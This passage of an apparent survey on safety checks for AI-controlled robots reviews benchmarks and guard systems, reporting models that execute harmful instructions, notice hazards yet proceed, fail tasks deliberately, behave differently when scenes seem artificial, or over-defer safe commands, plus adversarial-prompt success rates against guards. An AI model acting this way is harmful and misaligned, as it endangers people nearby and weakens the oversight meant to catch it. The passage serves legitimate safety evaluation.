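where *p* is the chance of error, *L* the loss and *A* the cost of asking. Here the threshold is 5/10,000, or 0.05%.

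The least reliable number in this calculation is usually *p*, because the agent estimates it. A robot that misreads a smudged 7 as a 1 may be confident that it has the right vial, so its estimate can be lowest for the worst mistakes. If the agent puts its error chance at 0.01% when it is really 1%, it will not ask for approval, and each discard carries an expected loss of 100. As with rare spills, checking the estimate takes a long record, here about 6,000 correct discards in a row. Until the laboratory has that record, a fixed rule for which kinds of discard require approval is safer than relying on the agent's confidence.

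The calculation also assumes that the person always catches the mistake. If the person catches only a fraction *c* of mistakes, asking is worthwhile when *c* × *p* × *L* exceeds *A*. That fraction is likely to fall as the number of requests grows. For example, a robot might discard 200 items a day, of which ten are valuable samples, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are empty tubes. A chemist who gets ten requests a day might catch 90% of the errors, while one who gets 200 might approve most of them unread and catch 30%.

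| What the robot asks about | Expected loss prevented per day | Cost of asking | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the ten samples | 900 | 50 | 850 |
| All 200 items | 300 | 1,000 | −700 |

A rule that sends every irreversible action for approval can therefore be worse than no approvals at all. Waghmare and Sufi's results suggest how quickly requests accumulate. They replayed recorded runs of software agents through a gate that requires approval for any action outside its two most reversible classes. The gate would have made 1,904 requests in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run. It also flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action. Nobody answered these requests, so the replay measures their number but not how carefully people would read them. Throwing away an empty tube may be as final as throwing away a sample, so irreversibility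 alone is too broad a trigger, and the rule also has to take into account the size of the loss.

Some losses, such as a chemist's eyesight or a tissue sample from a patient who has died, are irreplaceable and have no agreed value. Setting *L* very high pushes the threshold towards zero, so under the formula the robot asks every time, but only because someone chose that number. It is more honest to state the rules directly: the robot never discards such a sample without approval, and it never takes certain risks with people, even with approval.

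Often the laboratory can avoid the choice by postponing the irreversible step, one of the remedies Zhai and colleagues propose for software. The robot could move unwanted samples to a holding shelf, refrigerated if necessary, and a chemist could review the whole shelf on Friday. Until then, correcting a mistaken discard only requires bringing the sample back from the shelf. Pouring, cutting and heating allow no such delay, so they need approval before the robot starts.

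## Simulated tests: do agents respect safety rules without enforcement?

How many approvals and checks a robot needs depends partly on how its agent behaves without them. Researchers measure this by giving agents tasks in simulated homes with nothing to stop them. The scores tend to mix three abilities:

- refusing an instruction that is plainly harmful, such as an order to pour acid over a colleague's samples
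- noticing a hazard that nobody mentioned, such as bleach in the beaker that is about to receive acid
- completing a permitted task within limits, such as carrying a bottle across the room without hitting anyone

An agent can be good at one of these and bad at the others. An agent that can't finish any task will also do little harm, so a low harm rate alone is weak evidence of safety.

### Refusing a harmful instruction

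*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 750 household tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator, of which 450 were hazardous and 300 were harmless tasks for comparison. An agent could refuse a task or write a plan, which the simulator then carried out. The researchers counted a violation when the agent achieved the harmful goal. They judged this by the final state of the simulated objects, and separately by asking GPT-4 whether the plan was likely to work.

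The nine agent designs tested all ran on GPT-4, and none was given any hint about safety. On explicit orders such as "Break the Vase", the most cautious design, ReAct, refused 10% of the hazardous tasks, and most designs refused none. By GPT-4's assessment, the worst design produced working plans for 69% of these tasks. ReAct refused more often when an order named the harm than when it only described a harmful act. In a set of 100 tasks worded at four levels of abstraction, it refused 48% of the vaguest orders, such as "Causing harm to property", but only 19% of the most concrete, such as putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on.

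Yin and colleagues also estimated how often agents failed on purpose, assuming that the harmless and hazardous tasks were equally hard. The main evidence for this assumption is that plans for both average about five steps. If an agent completes 70% of the harmless tasks it accepts but only 56% of the hazardous ones, the estimate treats the 14-point difference as deliberate failures. By this estimate, ordinary planning failures were more common than refusals and deliberate failures combined for all nine designs.

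Current models have refused more often, but on different tasks from those in SafeAgentBench, so the 10% refusal rate there is not directly comparable with the rates below. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on a simulated robot arm. Their benchmark, LBJ-Bench, has 91 hazardous scenes in which completing the instruction always causes harm, so the only safe response is to decline. Each scene comes with three rewritten instructions, giving 273 episodes per model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each refused 72.2% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 56.8%. Across all twelve models, the refusal rate was 27.3%, and 37.4% of episodes ended in harm.

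Disguising the request made little difference. The twelve models caused harm in 37.5% of episodes with the plain instructions and in 36.7% with rewrites that combined vague names with an everyday excuse. This result helps in interpreting ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a newer Google benchmark that tests whether robot systems resist jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to make a model break its safety rules. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports Google's figure of 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. The same model still caused harm in 23.8% of LBJ-Bench episodes, so susceptibility to trickery is not its main problem there.

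Explicit refusals were also rare in a test on real robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, in which three AI systems controlled two-armed robots. In 300 trials of five hazardous tasks, the systems explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

### Noticing a hazard nobody mentioned

Early tests of this ability asked models questions about text or images instead of having them act. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's original ASIMOV benchmark, which draws partly on hospital injury reports. The benchmark scores a model by how often its yes-or-no safety judgements match people's, as *Gemini Robotics* (2025) explains. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% across the whole benchmark. In a comparison of written rule sets, it scored 89.7% with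 no rules, 87.6% with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and 94.7% with a constitution that Gemini had written.

The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, added video. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) found that models performed differently on text than on images and video. Smaller models, and models given less computing time per answer, typically did worse, which is a problem for robots because they need answers quickly.

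A model may correctly label an instruction as unsafe and still carry it out. In a separate part of the LBJ-Bench study, the researchers showed each model the same scenes and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be a safety risk. Ten of the twelve models answered yes for more than 87% of the hazardous instructions. GPT-6 Astra, for example, answered that closing a microwave with a cat in the door's path was risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat.

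Part of this gap may arise because asking about risk is itself a hint. The researchers also asked only about hazardous instructions, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) also tested safe actions. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 99.2% of the unsafe actions, but also 22.7% of the safe ones.

A comparison within LBJ-Bench avoids this problem because it uses only what the models did while acting. In some scenes, the original instruction states the harm, as in "pick up the knife and place it on the baby". In others, the wording is harmless, as in "turn on the stove", and a model can find the danger only by looking at the picture. Gemini 4 Argon refused 90.1% of episodes in the first group and 54.9% in the second. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 49.4% and 4.9%.

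The models' notes give some idea of why. In 48.7% of the harmful episodes, the notes never mention the victim or the hazard. In another 26.2%, they mention it but show no sign that the model saw a danger, often only as a place to put something. Claude Fable 5.2, however, noted a danger and went ahead anyway in two-thirds of its harmful episodes. In one, it put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guards against a collision but not against poisoning. The models wrote these notes after choosing their actions, so they may have noticed hazards that they didn't mention. Still, reminding them that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings raised refusals from 27.3% to 36.6% and cut harm from 37.4% to 30.4%, which suggests that they often had the knowledge but did not apply it.

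All the hazards in LBJ-Bench are present from the start, but CAPSafe also includes hazards that arise during a task. It has 243 long household tasks, in scenes with an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. For example, an agent asked to microwave a slice of potato may have to take a metal spoon out of the microwave, choose a potato that has not expired, and close the fridge afterwards. Every task has at least one safe plan, so refusing is never the correct response. A rule-based checker tests each action before the simulator carries it out, then inspects the scene at the end.

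Gemini 3 Pro safely completed 78.19% of these tasks, and the other eight models stayed below 65%. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate at judging single actions, with 92.6% correct against Gemini's 88.2%, so skill at spotting hazards did not predict safe planning. Perception errors cannot explain the failures, because every agent received a complete written description of the scene.

The timing of safety checks matters when harm is irreversible. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes IS-Bench, an earlier benchmark with 161 scenarios and 388 risks, which tests some safety conditions before every step and others only at the end. A test of only the final state would pass a robot that left a pan burning and later put the fire out. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer on IS-Bench, but they completed fewer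 tasks.

### Completing a permitted task within limits

One part of ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether models respect a robot's physical limits, such as how much it can lift and how far it can reach. *ARC* (2026) reports that every major model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together.

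Those models date from 2025. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. They also introduce ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether models that direct other robot software enforce safety constraints, recognise physically impossible tasks and ask a person when something is unclear. In another test, ER 2 had to find the moment in a video when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and its average error was 0.96 seconds. That may be fine for coffee, but a laboratory robot that pours acid for an extra second could overfill a flask.

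Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the model's ability to stop for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the company's newest vision-language-action model as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. EconoTimes reports a 96% success rate for the system in a Mercedes-Benz pick-and-pack pilot, but that figure does not distinguish harmless misses from broken parts in the other 4%.

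*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures success and collisions separately for vision-language-action models. The benchmark has 75 tasks in five groups, four of which test motion: grasping objects by a safe part, working with people, avoiding clutter, and avoiding hands that hold objects. The researchers first trained each model on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. In the tests, any safety violation ended the attempt and counted as a failure.

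The best model overall, π0.5, succeeded in 83% to 89% of attempts at working with people but in only 51% to 59% of attempts near hands holding objects. At the hardest level of the tasks near hands, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts and collided in 10.0%, so nearly four in ten failed without a collision. In such failures across the benchmark, robots typically halted, wavered until time ran out or picked up the wrong object. A conventional motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87.0% of attempts and never collided.

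A robot can also become less safe with little change in its success rate. In the easiest clutter tasks, rearranging the objects lowered π0.5's success rate only slightly, from 58.0% to 56.3%, but more than doubled its collision rate, from 2.7% to 6.3%.

### Safer, or only more capable?

The three abilities do not reliably improve together. In SafeAgentBench, GPT-4 completed more harmless tasks than the open-source models, but it refused or deliberately failed explicitly hazardous tasks at an average rate within three percentage points of theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the others on long tasks with a safety requirement, but only slightly better at avoiding inherently hazardous tasks. Cui and colleagues' fifth group of tasks, which tests whether a model rejects unsafe instructions, shows a similar split. RoboBrain 2.0 rejected 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of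 subtle traps, while RynnBrain rejected 56% and 36%, respectively.

The table below compares current models on LBJ-Bench. The last column roughly corrects for clumsiness by leaving out failed episodes and giving harm as a share of the rest, which ended in either harm or a safe refusal.

| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused while acting | Failed | Caused harm | Harm, leaving out failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
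| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7% | 10.6% | 35.2% | 54.2% | 84% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 23.8% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 9.5% | 31.1% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 23.8% | 63.4% | 83% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 46.9% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% | 47% |
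| Gemma 4 31B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 83.5% | 16.5% | 100% |

On this test, the flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI refused more and caused less harm than the same companies' less capable, cheaper models. But Grok 4.7, also a flagship, caused harm nearly twice as often as Gemini 4 Argon, so capability alone does not explain the difference. The developers' safety training may explain part of it. The cheaper models matter in practice because their speed and price make them more likely to run a robot.

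Qwen3-VL-235B has the lowest harm rate in the table, but it failed almost every task. Gemma 4 31B never refused. If an engineer chose either model for its low harm rate, the next, more competent version could cause more harm than expected.

Vision-language-action models show this most clearly. Chang, Yang and colleagues trained three of them further on demonstrations that taught the tasks but contained no hazards. Harm rose from 19.0% to 34.6% for π0.5, from 2.0% to 13.8% for its predecessor π0, and from 1.1% to 11.0% for OpenVLA. These models cannot refuse in words, so the researchers counted staying still as a refusal. After the extra training, none of the three ever stayed still.

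### What the judges and simulators miss

Some of these results rely on a language model as judge. In a SafeAgentBench study with 1,008 human ratings, GPT-4's judgments matched people's on about 90% to 92% of the plans. That is accurate enough to distinguish a design that carries out 69% of hazardous tasks from one that carries out 9%, but not to rank designs a few points apart. GPT-4 also helped write the tasks and powered the agents, so the same weaknesses could affect the tasks, the plans and the judgments.

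LBJ-Bench uses the simulator's state to determine whether harm occurred, and the majority of three human annotators agreed with the result in 98 of 100 sampled episodes. GPT-6 Luna, one of the tested models, classified refusals as being about safety or something else, such as an object out of reach. The annotators also agreed with 98 of 100 of those classifications.

A simulator can be unrealistic even when there is agreement about what happened in it. Objects in LBJ-Bench are rigid and have no temperature, contents or damage. "Fire" means that a tissue box is resting on a lit burner. The researchers left out chemical burns and gas leaks, which are among the main dangers in a laboratory, because the simulator could not represent them. AI2-THOR has no "wet" state, so it cannot register a spill. LIBERO-Safety detects collisions, but Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully capture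 contact forces, hardware delays or unpredictable people.

The simulated sensors are also unusually good. Every hazard in LBJ-Bench is in view of the main camera. LIBERO-Safety adds noise to the images, which raised π0.5's collision rate only from 2.7% to 3.3%, but noise is a milder fault than a camera that freezes while the arm keeps moving. The hands in LIBERO-Safety can move, but only along paths that the test specifies, so it doesn't cover spontaneous reactions such as reaching across the robot to grab a falling cup.

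The models may also behave differently when they think a scene is artificial. Before LBJ-Bench added a sentence saying that the home and everything in the pictures were real, models often called the baby a doll and then acted on it.

These scores also don't give accident rates. The researchers chose the scenes for their hazards, and nobody knows how often a household robot would meet similar ones. If one request in 1,000 came in such a scene, a robot with Gemini 4 Argon's harm rate of 23.8% would cause harm about once in 4,200 requests, or every seven months at 20 requests a day. If one in 100 did, it would cause harm about every three weeks. With no harm in 273 independent episodes, the true rate in scenes like these could still be as high as about 1.1%, at 95% confidence.

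## Experiments: checking plans before the robot acts

The agents in those simulated tests had nothing to stop them. A plan check adds a first barrier before the robot acts, when correcting a mistake takes little more than time. The checks researchers have built differ mainly in where their rules come from and whether a language model or ordinary code makes the final decision.

### Rules in the prompt

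An early approach was to put the rules in the language model's prompt. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to propose tasks for a fleet of Google DeepMind robots that worked in four office buildings over seven months. The prompt included a "robot constitution" whose first three rules adapt Asimov's Three Laws. Self-protection ranks above obedience because the researchers worried that people would ask for tasks that could damage the robots. Other rules ban tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment. The last group says that the robot has one arm and should not lift anything heavier than a book.

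A second call to a language model then checked each proposal against the same constitution. In a sample of 259 proposals, 31 were unsafe or impossible, and the check rejected 17 of them. It also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable ones. The share of proposals that were acceptable rose only from 88% before the check to 93% after it. Human operators caught the 14 unsafe or impossible proposals that passed the check.

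The constitution's written rules raised the share of safe proposals from 18% to 70% in five scenes that the researchers had stocked with hazards such as sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. But Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt cannot guarantee that a model follows its instructions, so they also relied on protections outside the model. The robots paused when the force on a joint exceeded a threshold, staff removed dangerous objects in advance, and a person kept every robot in view unless its workspace was fenced off.

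### From general rules to constraints on a map

RoboGuard uses a language model to interpret the rules and ordinary code to decide whether a plan follows them. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A language model separate from the planner turns these into temporal-logic constraints. It receives the rules, a list of the robot's functions and the current map, but not the user's request, so a malicious prompt that misleads the planner does not reach the model that writes the constraints.

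The map is a graph of places and objects. In one example it showed a person at a place called ground_21, and the model wrote

G ¬goto(ground_21)

which means that the robot must never drive there. The reason it gave was the risk of a collision. For a doorway, it wrote

G(goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway))

which is meant to let the robot pass through but not block the way.

The code then builds an automaton from all the constraints and runs the plan through it, one action at a time. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise the code discards the plan and returns the safety constraints instead. This is a simplified form of Tůmová and colleagues' minimum-violation planning, with safety always ranked above the user's request. The code accepts or rejects the plan as a whole, so one forbidden step also prevents the robot from carrying out the permitted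 ones.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the generated constraints, whatever the planner proposes, but not that those constraints are the right ones. If the laboratory's map labeled the storeroom "ground_7", for example, RoboGuard's model would probably write no constraint for that room, because its instructions are not to infer much from generic names. A plan to drive in would then pass the check.

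An incomplete map causes the same problem. In one test, the researchers asked a physical robot to find a person and drive into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard generated a constraint that ruled out approaching them. If the software had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no constraint to enforce.

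The doorway formula shows that a constraint can also be wrong itself. Its terms refer to the robot's actions, not its position. After driving to the doorway, the robot satisfies the formula as soon as it takes any other action, such as answering a question, even if it is still blocking the door.

### Results under adversarial prompting

The researchers tested seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit, entering a restricted area and driving into a person. They worded the request for each behaviour in ten ways and tested each wording in three types of simulated environment, for 210 trials per condition. GPT-4o served as both the planner and the model that wrote the constraints. The table gives the share of trials in which the harmful request succeeded.

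| Condition | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| General adversarial prompt | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial prompt prepared for the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Attacker also knows RoboGuard's decisions | Not tested | 2.5% |
| Attacker also knows the map | Not tested | 2.9% |
| Attacker also knows the constraints | Not tested | 3.8% |
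| Attacker knows all of this | Not tested | 5.2% |

The planner already refused nearly every plain request, so these results mainly measure protection against deliberate manipulation. That protection was strong, even when the attacker knew exactly how the system worked. The remaining failures came from missing or inadequate constraints. For example, the model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer can also be a weapon.

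The model wrote much better constraints when it reasoned step by step. In the simulated office building, harmful requests succeeded in 4.3% of trials when the model reasoned through each rule and in 12.8% when it wrote the constraints directly. Making the model's output more random raised the rate without reasoning to 25.7% but did not change the rate with reasoning.

RoboGuard also worked with other rules. For a simulated disaster-response robot, the researchers replaced the original three rules with "do not obstruct first responders" and "avoid hazardous areas". Adversarial prompts succeeded in 97.5% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.5% with it.

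The physical tests used a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. With adversarial prompting, all 35 harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. The robot completed all ten safe tasks in both conditions. With no successes in 35 independent trials, the true attack success rate could be as high as 8% at 95% confidence, so the physical result is compatible with the simulated ones. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the lack of successful attacks with RoboGuard to easier scenes.

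The evidence about false refusals is weaker. After ten approvals in ten attempts, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 26%. The safe tasks were also easy, such as finding a lost computer or checking whether a door was closed. None required the robot to bring something to a person. If RoboGuard generated the ground_21 constraint in the laboratory, the robot could not deliver the solvent to the chemist who had ordered it.

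### Asking instead of refusing

RoboGuard can only accept or replace a plan, but sometimes a system should ask a question instead. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added this option in SafeGate, described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. SafeGate checks a command before any planning starts. It uses a language model to check for hazards in the command, in the surroundings and in what is known about the person being served. Each check covers physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous after-effects. The scheme draws on ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. The model also lists any missing information.

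Code then matches each hazard to a template, written by people, that states how to prevent it. Fixed rules make the decision:

- SafeGate rejects the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent.
- It defers to a person if crucial information is missing or a hazard has no template.
- In most other cases it authorises the command.

An authorised command comes with a "task safety contract", which lists conditions that must hold throughout the task, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot at once. For the solvent errand, the contract might require the bottle to stay upright, the recipient to be at the bench before the robot releases the bottle, and the robot to halt immediately if someone steps into its path. Software simulates the plan symbolically to check it against the contract, and a monitor enforces the same contract while the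 robot works.

Obi and colleagues tested the gate on 230 commands, of which 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe and the rest were ambiguous. They compared it with two language models prompted to make the same three-way choice, with RoboGuard, and with SELP, a planner that derives its constraints from the wording of the command.

| Method | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
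| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Cannot defer |

The two language models avoided unsafe commands partly by deferring many safe ones to a person. GPT-4o deferred 48.2% of the safe commands and Gemini 79.5%, while SafeGate deferred only 4.8%. People asked to review that many commands would tend to answer carelessly. But SafeGate also deferred in only 28.3% of the ambiguous cases, where the benchmark counted deferring as correct. A laboratory that often handles unlabelled bottles might prefer GPT-4o's caution.

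RoboGuard did far worse in the SafeGate study than in its own tests, where no more than 5.2% of harmful requests succeeded. Ravichandran and colleagues had tested it with requests that openly broke one of their three rules, whereas many of the hazards in the SafeGate study depend on something unstated, such as what is in a bottle the robot is asked to bring from the fridge. In 30 simulated scenes built around such hazards, RoboGuard authorised 28 of the tasks and SafeGate authorised none.

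The comparison probably favours SafeGate, because Obi and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the gate, and they had RoboGuard judge commands although its designers built it to check plans. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how often RoboGuard would fail in use. Still, it shows that a low failure rate on blatant requests is weak evidence that a system will catch less obvious hazards.

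None of these figures measures the safety contracts. The 230 commands tested only the gate, and in the simulated scenes SafeGate blocked every task before a contract could take effect. The physical tests used contracts, but Obi and colleagues report only that they were useful and give no counts.

### Who writes the rules

Handwritten rules for particular hazards can work very well on those hazards. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. One rule runs before the robot pours anything and stops the robot if the target is not on a list of things that can safely get wet. This rule alone covered 96 of 250 hazardous scenarios from SafeAgentBench, the benchmark of household tasks described earlier.

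The agent completed 78.57% of the hazardous tasks in the worst category, breakage, when it ran without the rules, and none in any of the ten categories when it ran with them. The rules also slightly reduced the share of safe tasks it completed, from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13. Checking the conditions took about a millisecond.

The zero is less impressive than it looks because the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The pouring rule also fails on the laboratory's main example. Beakers would surely be on the list of things that may get wet, so it would let the robot pour acid into a beaker of bleach.

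Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from ten general guidelines and 25 example scenarios. On new scenarios, nearly everything these rules stopped was dangerous (95.56% precision), but they missed about three in ten dangerous cases (70.96% recall). One rule against heating unsuitable objects missed a kettle filled with wine. In another case, o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring into a complete ban, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

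Safety manuals and chemical labels already contain many rules for laboratories. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a language model to translate these rules into a form that software can check. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the main ingredient of bleach, the translation specifies both substances, the actions covered (pour, transfer and mix), the condition and the response. A compiler turns this into a monitor that blocks the pour if the destination already holds the other substance. Unlike the AgentSpec pouring rule, the monitor accounts for the beaker's contents, but it needs a correct record of every container. It checks each action as the controller proposes it, so it can respond to changes after planning.

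The paper's main result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% in simulation. Unnecessary interventions also fell, from 11.3% to 6.2%. Both sets of runs used monitors, but the first used translations from an untrained language model, and the second used translations from LabGuard's trained model with some additional corrections. The comparison therefore shows the value of better translation, but doesn't measure how much a monitor helps compared with having none.

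A separate test replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scripted scenarios. LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe ones and raised seven false alarms. With perfectly translated rules, the monitors caught 54, 13 more than before, and raised four false alarms. Catching the other 16 would have required kinds of monitor that LabGuard doesn't have, such as one that tracks heat from a chemical reaction.

Yang and colleagues tested one deliberately difficult pouring task with and without monitors. With monitors, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt, and the success rate rose from 10% to 40%. But a filter on the arm's movements brought violations down to 0.9 by itself, so the chemical rules can't account for most of the drop in violations.

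### Judging a plan without written rules

A language model can also judge a plan without a list of rules. This is difficult when harm depends on several steps that look harmless and are far apart. For example, a robot might pour detergent into a glass and, much later, empty the glass into a coffee maker. To catch such harm, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) first strips the room description of objects that play no part in the plan. A language model then judges one action at a time. After each approved action, a second call to a model updates a record of where each object is and what has happened to it.

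To test this, they took 750 household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into some of them. They compared PROTEA with the simpler method of showing a model the whole plan and the whole room at once. The simpler method worked well with some models. xAI's Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% of the harmful plans, and 92.9% of the plans it flagged were harmful. Microsoft's Phi-4 caught only 50.7%. It did worst when ordinary steps separated the harmful ones.

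Step-by-step checking substantially improved detection for Phi-4 and two other models that had missed many harmful plans. Grok-3-mini performed worse with it because it raised more false alarms. It still caught 94.6% of harmful plans, but only 68.9% of the plans it flagged were harmful. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B also raised more false alarms. When these models judged actions in isolation, they treated ordinary ones, such as walking towards a bin or switching on a second light, as threats. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the model.

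The hardest category for all the models was the loss of important items, such as a robot throwing away keys or a phone. This supports the laboratory's explicit rule that the robot must ask before discarding samples, because the rule does not depend on a model recognising an object's value.

### Small tests and few robots

In most of these trials, the same researchers designed the check, chose or wrote its rules and assembled much of the test. The RoboGuard trial used three rules and seven harmful behaviours that clearly broke them. The SafeGate team wrote both the benchmark and the first set of hazard templates. The AgentSpec team used someone else's benchmark but read its risk descriptions before writing their rules. A real laboratory has many more rules, written without robots in mind, and some of them conflict.

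Evidence from physical robots is scarcer still. Only the RoboGuard study reports how often its check stopped harmful plans on a physical robot, and it used a single robot with no arm. AutoRT used physical robots, but the figures for its check cover proposed tasks, not what happened when the robots carried them out. AgentSpec's embodied tests and all of LabGuard's tests took place in simulation. The PROTEA study used a physical arm to show that a harmful plan could be carried out, and the arm threw a container of medicine in the bin. The study did not test whether PROTEA would have stopped that plan.

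Many of the language models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones might write better constraints and notice more hazards, but attackers can use newer models too. Stronger models would not fix a wrong map or help with events that happen after the check.

A laboratory could learn more from a trial with its own rules and errands, including plenty of harmless ones. To show with 95% confidence that a check refuses fewer than one useful errand in 20, the laboratory would need about 59 approvals in a row. At 20 errands a day, that would take a few days. Showing that the check misses fewer than one dangerous plan in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a miss, which the laboratory could safely run only in simulation.

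## Experiments: watching, stopping and recovering while the robot acts

A plan that passes every check can still go wrong once the robot moves, because its grip slips or someone walks into its path. The software then has to notice the problem, choose a response and carry it out with whatever the robot can still do. Qin and colleagues' governance layer handles all three steps, though they have tested it only in simulation.

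### One errand through the governance layer

The layer has six components, and the laboratory's solvent errand would pass through all of them. If the agent asks to grasp the bottle, the first component, capability admission, looks up the grasping skill's label. In Qin and colleagues' example, the label requires a visible object and a ready arm, rates the risk as medium, and allows the skill on a physical robot only with a guard. Admission can accept the request, reject it, defer it until it becomes valid, or escalate it to a supervisor.

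The policy guard then checks this grasp against limits on force, speed, location and number of retries, and here it lowers the force and speed. Once the grasp starts, the execution watcher tracks progress, elapsed time, retries and changes in the surroundings, such as a person approaching the arm.

The recovery and rollback manager chooses the response. It can allow a limited number of retries, run a recovery skill, return the robot to an earlier safe state, switch to a lower-risk mode, end the attempt so the agent can replan, or ask a person to take over. On this errand, it pauses the robot while the person is near and repositions the robot if the grip becomes unstable.

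The choice must depend on what the robot is holding. In the example label, the rollback for a grasp is to release the object and retract the arm. That works while the bottle is still on the shelf, but once the robot has lifted the bottle, the same rollback drops it.

The human override interface lets a supervisor approve actions in advance, interrupt them or take control, and it shows the reason for each escalation. The audit log records the proposal, every decision and alert, and what people did. After a breakage, an investigator could use the log to work out whether the rule, the watcher or the grasp had failed.

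### The simulated trials

Qin and colleagues simulated an arm on a mobile base and ran 1,000 trials for each combination of method and task. Half the trials contained an unauthorised request. In the other half, one of six equally common problems occurred during execution: too much force, too much speed, too many retries, a failed outcome, entry into a forbidden zone, or a person coming too close. A separate experiment introduced recoverable failures such as missed grasps and blocked paths.

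The researchers compared the full layer with five simpler methods. One had no checks, one applied fixed rules before each action, and one relied on checks built into each skill. The other two were the researchers' own reconstructions of AutoRT's constitution and RoboGuard, both of which check plans only before execution.

| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during execution | Violations that continued unsafely | Failures recovered | Successful rollbacks |
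| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% | 41.1% |
| AutoRT-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% | 0% |
| RoboGuard-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% | 0% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% | 53.3% |

The watcher detected 75.8% of failed outcomes and 73.5% of speed violations, but only 50.3% of entries into forbidden zones and 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close.

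The researchers also removed one component at a time. In these runs, the full layer intercepted 97.2% of unauthorised actions. This rate fell to 50.9% without admission, 56.7% without the policy guard and 79.3% without human override. Without the watcher, the layer detected no violations during execution and all of them continued. Without the recovery manager, the recovery rate fell from 93.0% to 31.1%.

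### Results that were largely settings

The 61.3% detection rate is mostly a number that the researchers put in. The simulated watcher does not have to recognise a person in a camera image. When a violation occurs, it detects it with a preset probability *s*, which depends on the environment. Qin and colleagues' Proposition 2 gives the result:

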